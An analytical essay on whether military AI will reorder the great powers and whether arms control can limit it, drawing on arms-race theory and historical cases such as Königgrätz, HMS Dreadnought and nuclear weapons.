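# AI arms races, the balance of power and the case for arms control treaties

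## What are an AI arms race and arms control?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and war often make two claims. The first is that the military use of AI will change which states dominate the world, much as gunpowder, the battleship and the atomic bomb supposedly did. The second is that rival states should therefore limit AI weapons by treaty, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

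The prediction makes the advice harder to follow, because the more a government expects a weapon to decide which country is most powerful, the less it wants to give that weapon up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth rank a weapon's military value above every other factor that makes states want or refuse limits. The advice and the prediction also both depend on terms that people use loosely, especially "arms race".

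### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up its weapons largely in response to the other's build-up. The phrase became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building warships against one another. It returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with the nuclear weapons and missiles of the 1950s and 1960s, as James Lewis recounts in *AI and Arms Races*, an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

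Scholars commonly require an unusual jump in military spending or forces before they call a build-up an arms race. Most would not count the routine replacement of old equipment, even when it is done with a particular enemy in mind. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter test in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI. Wallace required at least two states of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. He took 4 to 5% a year after inflation as the historical average, and counted as arms races those cases where growth passed 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. Other scholars use a different threshold or no exact one.

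States that only want to be safe can still end up racing. The usual explanation is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, a problem called the security dilemma that Robert Jervis described in 1978. In the First World War, for example, Germany pursued chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither side much advantage.

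Scharre sees the same trap in automation. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". A state that automates to avoid being at a disadvantage pushes its opponent to automate too, and commanders on both sides may end up with less control over the fighting.

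Scharre, drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, notes that making a rival less secure is sometimes a good idea because it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival responds in a way that cancels the gain or leaves both sides worse off. So the security dilemma gives states a reason to accept limits only where they expect such a response.

### Balance of power and international order

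The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. The international order is a wider concept that covers the ranking of states and the rules, alliances and institutions that the strongest states uphold.

The balance of power can shift considerably without changing the international order. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, shifted the balance by ending the American nuclear monopoly, but the United Nations remained, as did the two blocs then forming around Washington and Moscow. The order itself changed in 1991, though no new weapon caused the change. The Soviet Union broke up after its alliance had already dissolved, which left the United States as the only superpower.

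Official statements about AI tend to conflate the balance of power with order. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 predicts that the country with the biggest AI sector will set standards for the rest of the world and also gain "broad economic and military benefits". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this prediction in order to criticise it. Military benefits belong to the balance of power, while setting standards for other countries is a matter of order, so proof that AI wins battles would not show that the leading country will set those standards.

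A large enough lead in AI could in theory let one state remake the international order. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that this will happen. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any of them to exploit the gap. This is a premise of their argument and not a finding, though they point to how quickly the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with Western models despite American export controls.

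### Four things called military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, and the label covers at least four rather different things.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some weapons with this kind of automation are old, such as the systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Drones are a newer example, and Arbel and Tokson write that both Russia and Ukraine deploy drone models that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

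Decision support and targeting software sorts intelligence, suggests targets and helps with plans. It leaves the attack to people but shapes what they see and choose. In its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), until recently called the Department of Defense, lists a project for AI agents that would assist commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The difference between this software and autonomous weapons is smaller than it looks, because an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds may add very little to the decision despite being formally in charge.

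Cyber tools look for software flaws, which their users can then repair or exploit. A press report of August 2026, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, describes both uses of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Officials at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, argued that they needed Mythos to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Meanwhile, tests were under way to see how well it could break into protected foreign networks.

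Mythos is also a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, so the categories overlap. Companies build frontier models for many kinds of customers, including armed forces. The Department of War's strategy calls for giving three million civilian and military staff access to leading models, and for installing new ones within 30 days of their public release. Much of that use will be office work. But Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), call such models "inherently dual use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, because the ability to help with a cyberattack comes with the general skill, whether or not anyone wanted it.

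Autonomous weapons and frontier models pose very different problems for a treaty. Parties need a line that everyone can recognise, such as "no gas". "No AI" would not give them one, because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for things like predicting when an engine needs repair. Negotiators can at least try to describe an autonomous weapon and forbid it, as earlier governments forbade exploding bullets. A frontier model is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Those states did regulate particular industrial products without giving up chemistry, though with mixed success.

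An agreement on frontier models would therefore have to either restrict certain uses or control an ingredient such as compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run the models. Neither approach would replace the other kind of treaty, because a small program that steers a drone onto a tank does not need a frontier model, and limits on large data centres would probably not cover it.

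### Kinds of arms control

Arms control is agreement among states to limit the development, number, deployment or use of weapons. Agreements differ in which stage of a weapon's life they restrict.

| Stage | What the parties undertake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | To keep the underlying technology from spreading | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Development | Not to create the weapon | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
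| Production | To stay within agreed quantities | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, on battleships |
| Deployment | To keep the weapon out of certain places | Seabed Treaty, 1971, on nuclear weapons |
| Use | Not to use the weapon in war | Geneva Protocol, 1925, on poison gas |

Many treaties work at more than one stage. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids production and stockpiling, and the INF Treaty required both sides to destroy missiles they already had, rather than only capping their number. Arms control doesn't have to take the form of a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little to do with success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while Washington and Moscow showed some restraint over anti-satellite weapons with no formal agreement. They also stress that most of the time states compete in weapons without arms control of any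 sort.

The stage at which arms control applies matters a good deal for AI. Companies already sell frontier models around the world, so a promise never to develop them comes too late. A rule on use could still keep them out of decisions such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

Confidence-building measures are distinct from arms control and weaker. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building measures. They restrain neither country's AI, leave the balance between the two unchanged, and have no means of enforcement or verification (checking that the other side is keeping its word).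 A hotline may still prevent an accidental war, but it can't do what advocates of a treaty want.

### Is "arms race" the right name?

Many specialists dislike the phrase "AI arms race", mainly because private firms build frontier models, mostly for civilian customers, whereas governments ordered the missiles of the Cold War.

Lewis objects most strongly to the term "AI arms race". He argues that AI is a software tool and that making it is "largely a business competition" among dozens of companies seeking profit, so revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead. In earlier arms races one could count battleships or bombs, but nobody agrees on what to count in AI. He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

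Scharre objects that military spending on AI is too small to call this an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Including private investment would make the total far larger, but it would add little evidence of an arms race because most of that investment is unrelated to weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organisation can absorb the technology.

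The spending argument has weakened somewhat since. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for one office working on drones and autonomy, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42% larger than the current budget. Growth like that would easily exceed Wallace's threshold.

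However, actual spending may be far lower than the request. Most of the office's money depended on a separate budget measure known as a reconciliation bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). By November, a senior Democratic senator thought that Congress had run out of time for such a bill and that the defence total would end up closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the same office. The $6.2 billion is about 0.6% of the bill and far less than the request. It is a poor proxy for AI spending, since some of those drones have little AI in them and the armed forces buy AI under other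 headings. These figures also cover only the United States, while Wallace's test needs two countries.

The US Department of War itself uses the phrase "arms race" in its strategy. It describes commercial innovation as the fuel of the race and tells commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how far an AI system does what its makers intend. Vaynman and Volpe make a more careful case, treating states and firms as players in one competition because the same systems serve commerce and war. On their account, civilian leadership does little to keep the technology peaceful, because a state can hide military work behind commercial work that looks just like it. Private shipyards also built many of the battleships in the Anglo-German race before 1914, so private ownership alone can't settle whether AI development is an arms race. But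 those yards were filling orders from navies, and most buyers of AI are not armed forces.

Other critics worry about how the phrase affects policy. Arbel and Tokson point out that this competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. Knowledge also spreads, so a leader who speeds up may help the rival speed up too. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 reasoning model four months after the American company OpenAI had shown, with o1, that the approach worked. Worse, in their view, talk of a race can start one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. People use claims about a race to justify spending and export controls, then cite the spending and controls as proof of the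 race. Companies have found the story useful too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind their Chinese competitors.

These are good reasons to be suspicious when a lobbyist or a general says "race". The rivalry may still be real, because a race that began as rhetoric becomes real once both sides are buying weapons because of it. The term "arms race" fits best when governments arm themselves with AI and give a rival's progress as the reason, and it fits badly when companies compete for customers. An arms control treaty would bind governments directly, but it could bind companies only through laws that each government was willing to pass and enforce at home.

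## Did earlier weapons change the order among great powers?

Predictions that AI will reorder the great powers usually assume that it will follow a pattern set by earlier weapons, in which one state masters a new weapon before its rivals, defeats them and rises in the ranking. Common examples are gunpowder artillery, the Prussian breech-loading rifle, the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* and the atomic bomb. Whether these examples fit the pattern depends mostly on how quickly rivals got the same weapon and what other advantages the winner had.

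### Gunpowder and the new fortresses

In September 1494 King Charles VIII of France crossed the Alps with some 18,000 men to claim the kingdom of Naples. European armies had used cannon for well over a century, but his bronze guns were better, and light enough for horses to haul at the army's marching pace. The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494* reports that the French destroyed eight of northern Italy's main strongholds in little more than a year, and treats the invasion as the end of the heyday of the independent city states.

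Guns were bringing down castles in France and Spain during the fifteenth century. Geoffrey Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, notes that French artillery did much to win back English possessions in France in the 1430s and 1440s. In the 1480s Ferdinand and Isabella brought almost 180 siege guns against Granada, which had held out against Christian armies for centuries. By 1500 every major European state had a powerful siege train, so France never had siege guns to itself.

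Fortifications then caught up with cannon. Between about 1450 and the 1520s, Italian architects replaced high, thin walls with low, thick ones, broken up by projecting four-sided bastions. Attackers could no longer batter a hole in the wall and storm through it, so they had to surround the town and starve it. In 1557 the defenders of St Quentin went on resisting even after the French army had lost the battle outside, and after 1572 rebel towns in Holland and Zealand held out against Spain in the same way. Cannon had favoured large attackers, but bastions removed some of that advantage where defenders could pay for the masonry.

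Starving out towns took many men. Parker finds that the armies of the main European states grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710, and he links the first jump, in the 1530s, to these long sieges. Cheap infantry made the growth possible, since a pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week's wages.

In a 1955 lecture in Belfast, the historian Michael Roberts introduced the idea that all this amounted to a "military revolution". He placed it between 1560 and 1660 and argued that it began with tactics. Dutch and Swedish commanders drilled their infantry to fire in ranks. Drilled troops were too expensive to dismiss after each campaign, so rulers kept permanent armies, which required taxes and officials. According to Black's summary in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, Roberts held that the new way of fighting both allowed and required the modern state.

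Parker accepted that armies had grown but doubted most of Roberts's explanation. He pointed out that Italian states had kept professional standing armies in the fifteenth century, and that the Spanish infantry, which Roberts used as his example of a backward army, was organised in small companies and had plenty of firearms. Roberts's dates were also wrong, since the Emperor Charles V already had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before the Dutch reformer Maurice of Nassau was born.

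Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) gave more weight to fortresses and ships and extended the argument beyond Europe. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (Parker 2022), he restated the argument with four steps in land warfare: wall-breaking artillery in the 1430s, fortresses that could withstand it in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s and musket volleys in the 1590s. He also withdrew "trace italienne", his term for the new fortresses, after searching for its origin and finding no use earlier than his own 1972 book.

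Those steps took about 160 years, which is slow for a revolution. Jeremy Black argues that the big changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and that Roberts therefore picked a relatively quiet century. Parker answers with a model from evolutionary biology, in which short bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability. That model may describe the history correctly, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a historian can nearly always find a burst somewhere. In *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, Black also objects that the debate draws attention to Spain, Italy and the Low Countries and away from places such as the British Isles and eastern Europe.

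Parker's boldest claim is that these innovations shifted power between Europe and the rest of the world. He writes that by 1775 they had allowed small groups of Europeans to control over a third of the world's land and dominate its oceans. J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, rejects this in *Myths of military revolution*. He argues that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe. They succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong states when they met them. Francisco Pizarro had about 170 men when he attacked the Inca empire. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman credits such conquests to native allies and European diseases. Artillery fortresses did not guarantee success either, as the Portuguese lost theirs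 at Mombasa to Oman in 1698.

Sharman's argument is more convincing on land. Most of the third of the world that Parker counts is Siberia and the Americas, where Europeans faced nothing like the Ottoman or Chinese armies. The older view is harder to dismiss at sea. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that constant war made Europeans unusually good at gunpowder weapons and at putting them on ships, and no Asian state sent fleets to blockade Lisbon or Amsterdam.

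Even in 1494 the guns may have done less than their reputation suggests. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the French seldom had to set up their cannon because fortresses tended to surrender as they approached. Fear of the guns could explain that, but so could politics. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* (Clough, 1995) describes a Neapolitan army that was supposed to march north and attack Milan, France's ally. The pope demanded protection, so the king of Naples kept back some 650 men-at-arms and 2,500 light horse, which Clough thinks probably decided the campaign. The ruler of Bologna, whose city controlled the road, wanted his son made a cardinal and would not commit to Naples. Italian commanders were also used to campaigns in which both sides avoided battle, but the French and their Swiss infantry sacked towns, and the Swiss killed the wounded at Rapallo.

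The guns did not win France a lasting place in Italy either. According to EBSCO's *Charles VIII of France Invades Italy*, a coalition formed against Charles after he took Naples, and he left Italy in 1495 after an indecisive battle at Fornovo. Spain, which had the same kinds of weapon, eventually took both Naples and Milan. Parker estimates that the Spanish monarchy had 300,000 men in the 1630s, twice as many as France. By the first decade of the 1700s, he estimates, France had 400,000 and Spain about 50,000, though the Spanish figure leaves out its troops abroad. Both countries had muskets, siege guns and bastions throughout, so the weapons can't account for the reversal.

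Gunpowder seems to have made it more expensive to be a great power. Venice, Milan and Florence could not afford it for long. Among the states that could, the ranking still depended on revenue, population and luck in war.

### The needle gun at Königgrätz

Prussia defeated Austria near the Bohemian town of Königgrätz on 3 July 1866. Each side had about 220,000 men, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Prussian infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, a rifle loaded at the breech, the rear end of the barrel. A soldier could fire it about five times a minute and load it lying down. The Austrians had to push each round down the muzzle, which generally meant standing up. Their rifles had a longer range because gas leaked from the Dreyse's breech and weakened its shot.

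Austrian tactics wasted the range of the army's rifles. After losing to France in 1859, the Austrian army had adopted bayonet charges in close columns as its response to rifle fire. These charges were close to suicidal against the Prussian needle gun. At Königgrätz, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, half of them as prisoners, while Prussia lost about 9,000.

The ranking of states changed at once. Austria had to give up its place in German affairs, and Prussia organised the northern states into a confederation that excluded Austria, according to EBSCO's entry on the battle. Five years later, after beating France, Prussia turned the confederation into the German Empire, which soon became the strongest land power in Europe. This looks like the best evidence that a weapon can reorder the great powers.

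But Prussia had adopted the rifle in the 1840s, and Austrian officers had seen it work in 1864, when the two countries fought Denmark as allies. Any rival could have copied it. John Dredger, in *Tactics and Procurement in the Habsburg Military, 1866-1918*, blames Austria's defeat on its choice of offensive tactics against a better-armed enemy, and traces its inferior weapons to poor peacetime spending decisions.

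Prussia also had better organisation. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, moved three armies towards Bohemia along five railways, while the Austrians depended mainly on one line. Two of his armies fought at Königgrätz from the morning, and the third arrived on the Austrian flank in the afternoon. Dividing the armies was a gamble, because a quicker opponent might have beaten them one at a time. Battlefield Anomalies' *The Battle of Königgrätz Revisited* argues that better Austrian generals could have changed the course of the war in its early stages. Diplomacy also helped Prussia. Italy attacked Austria from the south and tied down a large Austrian force, and neither France nor Russia intervened.

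The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was nearly a test of how much the needle gun had contributed to Prussia's rise. Weapons and Warfare reports that within days of Königgrätz, every army in Europe was rushing to buy breech-loaders, many of them better than the Prussian one. When Prussia fought France four years later, the French infantry had the better rifle, the Chassepot, with about twice the range. Prussia still won and captured the French emperor, which suggests that the needle gun was not the main reason for its rise.

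The test is imperfect because by 1870 Prussia had excellent steel artillery from Krupp, which did much of the damage that its rifles could not. So different weapons mattered in each war, while Prussia had the railways, mass conscription and the general staff in both. Other countries copied the general staff, but Prussia kept an edge because no other staff had as much power over its army. Buying rifles was easier, but Dredger's *1866–1876* shows that Austrian reformers still struggled with bad spending decisions and internal rivalry after they had accepted that they needed breech-loaders.

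### HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German race

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. A typical battleship of the time had four heavy guns, a mixture of lighter ones, and a speed of about 18 knots. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines that drove it at 21 knots, so it could outshoot older battleships at long range and choose whether to fight them. Navies soon classed battleships as "dreadnoughts" or "pre-dreadnoughts".

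HMS Dreadnought put Britain's naval lead at risk, because Britain had by far the largest stock of pre-dreadnoughts. If only new ships counted, Germany could compete from a nearly equal start. British critics said so at the time. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, went ahead partly because other countries were going to build such ships anyway. The United States had already authorised two battleships with only heavy main guns, and Japan had begun a ship it meant to arm the same way.

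Britain kept its naval lead by building faster. Germany laid down its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907 and had none in service until October 1909. By then Britain had seven, counting battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but had less armour and more speed. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which joined its two coasts, before the larger ships could pass through, and it did not finish until June 1914.

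The race was still close enough to frighten the British public. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. The following spring the British government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912, and the leader of the opposition suggested 21 or more. Crowds demanded eight new ships at once, and the government ordered all eight. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, about half the number the government had warned of.

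| Ships in service, August 1914 | Britain | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | 20 | 13 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Battlecruisers | 9 | 4 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Both together | 29 | 17 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Pre-dreadnoughts | about 40 | about 22 | 1.8 to 1 |

The dreadnought made decades of investment in older battleships obsolete, but Britain's navy stayed ahead of Germany's. In 1914, Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was nearly as large as its lead in older battleships on any count. Counts for that year differ by a few ships because some were still on trials and Britain seized two that its yards had built for Turkey.

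Money is the simplest explanation. Britain relied on a small professional army and could spend heavily on ships, whereas Germany also needed a large army because it bordered France and Russia. From 1912 the German government shifted its priorities towards the army, and early in 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet, publicly accepted a ratio of ten German battleships to sixteen British. Britain had also settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which let it bring ships home from distant stations.

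The race did change how the two governments behaved towards each other, but *Dreadnought* was only partly responsible. Germany had passed its big naval laws in 1898 and 1900, years before the ship was built. *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, so Britain's lead in them counted for less and a German challenge looked more promising than it was. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss a limit on warships. The talks failed because Germany wanted a British promise of neutrality in return for building fewer ships, and Britain refused. Rival powers did not agree to cap their battleships until 1922, at Washington, after Germany had lost the war and its fleet.

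Parker imagines Nelson, who won the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, watching the battle of Jutland in 1916. Nelson would have been totally mystified by the steamships, torpedoes, radio intercepts and aerial spotters. Yet Britain had the strongest navy in the world on both dates, even though war at sea had changed almost beyond recognition.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

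There is little evidence that nuclear weapons changed the ranking of great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union led in 1945 because of their size and industry, and because Germany and Japan had lost the war. Britain and France continued to lose their empires after they built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan became two of the world's largest economies without nuclear weapons of their own. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear stockpile when it broke up in 1991. North Korea's weapons probably make an invasion less likely, but they have not made it a great power.

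The stronger claim about nuclear weapons is that they changed how states behave. Robert Jervis made the best-known case for it in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles removed that requirement. Once each side has a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after the worst attack the other can make, the losing side can still destroy the winning side, so neither can win in any useful sense.

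Jervis predicted from this that nuclear rivals would not fight each other on a large scale, that crises would be rare and usually leave things as they were, and that a lead in warheads would bring very little advantage. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives him some support. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, to get Soviet missiles off the island. A critic can reply that it was the Soviet leader who backed down.

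Keir Lieber and Daryl Press attack the theory in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that if secure retaliation had ended the contest, states should have relaxed. Instead the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, hunted each other's submarines, worked on missile defence, and competed for allies. Jervis knew this, and thought that American strategists who planned to fight and win a nuclear war were being illogical. The two camps therefore agree about most of what governments did but disagree about whether it made sense.

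Lieber and Press say that earlier weapons did change the order among great powers, because a second-strike capability can be hard to build and easy to lose. In a 2017 article they estimated how likely one American warhead was to destroy a hardened missile silo. Between 1985 and 2017, the chance rose from about 54% to 74% for a warhead on a land-based missile and from 9% to 80% for one on a submarine-launched missile.

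Both camps can use such figures to support their case. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and the warheads succeed or fail independently. If each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying its silo, a silo survives with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so about 83 missiles remain to strike back. If the chance is 80%, the survival probability falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and about four missiles remain. For Lieber and Press, going from 83 to four is a huge military change that a government would be foolish to ignore. Jervis could answer that four missiles might still destroy four cities, and that no leader would start a war at that risk. Real arsenals also include submarines and mobile launchers, which an attacker has to find first.

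No two nuclear powers have fought a major war, which fits Jervis's argument, though Soviet and Chinese troops fought on a smaller scale in 1969, as did India and Pakistan in 1999. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the victors' general satisfaction with what they had won would have been enough to keep the peace without nuclear weapons. That is hard to rule out with only one history to examine, but it seems unlikely that fear of the bomb made no difference to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who talked about it so much. On the narrower issue of competition, the record favours Lieber and Press's view that rivals keep competing even when each can destroy the other.

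### Niall Ferguson's comparison with 1945

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also draws on nuclear history in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution. He compares the present with the four years between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". His evidence for an American lead is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson writes that the United States would have such a model for at least six months before China did.

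Ferguson worries about what China might do in the meantime. President Xi could reasonably fear an American cyberattack on weaker Chinese systems, and because that risk grows the longer he waits, he might act first. The most likely target is Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Without invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and challenge the United States to stop it. Ferguson likens this to the Cuban missile crisis and thinks such a crisis is closer than most experts assume.

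He therefore wants the two governments to skip ahead to détente, the easing of tension that led to the arms control agreements of the 1970s. Together they would keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. (He also compares the leading American AI companies to the five mafia families of *The Godfather*, which is more entertaining than it is useful for the balance of power.)

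The monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is an odd precedent for the danger Ferguson describes. The Soviet Union built its own bomb rather than attack the United States or seize anything vital to the American bomb programme. It was not noticeably cowed either. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, when the United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Ferguson attributes the calm outcome to President Truman's self-restraint, and sees much less of it in Washington today. That may be part of the explanation, but any president would also have had practical reasons for restraint, because the bombs were few and hard to deliver and the Soviet army in Europe was enormous.

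States have since used force to stop a rival from catching up, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Because the country that was ahead attacked, this example supports Ferguson's view that China has something to fear, but gives less support to his prediction that China would move first.

His argument for arms control also conflicts with the history it draws on. He says China should want to talk now because it is behind. He may be right about China's interests, but by his own account the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces.

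The paper also compares the military and civilian uses of nuclear fission. Humanity now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors, and Ferguson takes this as a warning about which use of a technology prevails. But warheads and reactors are not really comparable units, since those 436 reactors supply about 9% of the world's electricity. Unlike fission, AI has also had mostly civilian users from early on.

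Ferguson does not claim that AI has already changed the ranking of states. He thinks press reports "almost certainly exaggerate" what it did for American forces in the 2026 war against Iran, and he points out that the United States could hit thousands of targets and still not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. His concern is the fear that such reports create. His history is therefore relevant to how rivals behave when one of them has a frightening lead, which is where nuclear weapons seem to have mattered most. It gives little support to the view that AI will decide which state becomes the most powerful.

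### Which weapons changed the ranking?

Prussia's victory over Austria at Königgrätz changed the ranking most clearly, though the war of 1870 suggests that Prussia would have been formidable even with worse rifles. Gunpowder pushed small rich states out of the top rank over several generations, but it didn't settle the order among the large ones. Nuclear weapons made the great powers more careful about fighting each other. *Dreadnought* came closest to changing neither the ranking nor the powers' willingness to fight each other, since the naval race had begun before it and Britain was still ahead at the end.

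All four are famous, which makes it risky to generalise from them, because writers remember the weapons that seem to have mattered. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, *Gloire*, in 1859, but Britain built a larger and better one within about two years. In 1870 the French army had high hopes for an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, but had kept it so secret that few of its soldiers knew how to use it well. In the 1880s a group of French naval thinkers, the Jeune École, believed that cheap torpedo boats would make British battleships obsolete. Britain developed fast escorts to counter them, later known as destroyers, and kept its lead. Almost nobody cites these weapons as precedents for AI. Including them would make the share of promising weapons that changed the order among great powers look much smaller.

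The order among great powers has also changed without a new weapon to explain it. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, while the United States had a small army and a modest navy. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. OpenAI has an interest in this reading of history because it sells a general-purpose technology, but the American example supports it.

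Only one of the four weapons coincided with a quick and lasting change in the ranking, even though a list of famous weapons would probably favor the theory that weapons make great powers. In that case, the loser could have bought the same rifle twenty years earlier. Inventing a weapon did little to guarantee an advantage either. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals saw it mainly as a way to get spotter planes for their battleships, as Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The Japanese and American navies turned it into a floating airfield.

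## What decides which states gain from a new military technology?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who adopts an innovation and who benefits from it depend largely on its price and on how much it disrupts the armed force adopting it. One of his cases is the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented and other navies learned to use. Other scholars look at how widely a technology spreads through a country's economy, how hard a weapon is to copy, or how good the people working with the machines are. Depending on the theory, the winner in AI could be the state that develops it first, a rival that copies it quickly, or a country that uses it in nearly every industry.

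### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz calls his explanation adoption-capacity theory. It deals with major changes in how armed forces fight, so using aircraft carriers and their planes as a striking force counts as an innovation, but the carrier on its own doesn't. Once one state has shown what an innovation can do, others can adopt it, look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

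Adopting an innovation takes money and organisational change. The financial cost is mainly the price per unit, which tends to be lower if the technology also has civilian buyers. Innovations also differ in how much an armed force must change its doctrine, training and career paths to use them. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz judges a force's capacity for such change by how broadly it defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago a lost war or change of regime last disrupted it.

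| Innovation | Financial cost | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Battleships of the *Dreadnought* era | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High |

Horowitz expects expensive innovations to strengthen states that are already powerful, because few others can pay for them. He expects cheap innovations to threaten those states. An innovation that requires a lot of reorganisation should give the first adopter a longer lead, since rivals can't just buy it.

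Aircraft carriers fit the theory well. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz writes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, while China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent. Most countries didn't try. They preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten a carrier, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

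Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but an armed force can use them without reorganising, and even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power. Cost was therefore the main limit on their spread. Many states that could have paid for a bomb relied on an American alliance instead. As knowledge spread and costs fell, poorer states could acquire nuclear weapons too.

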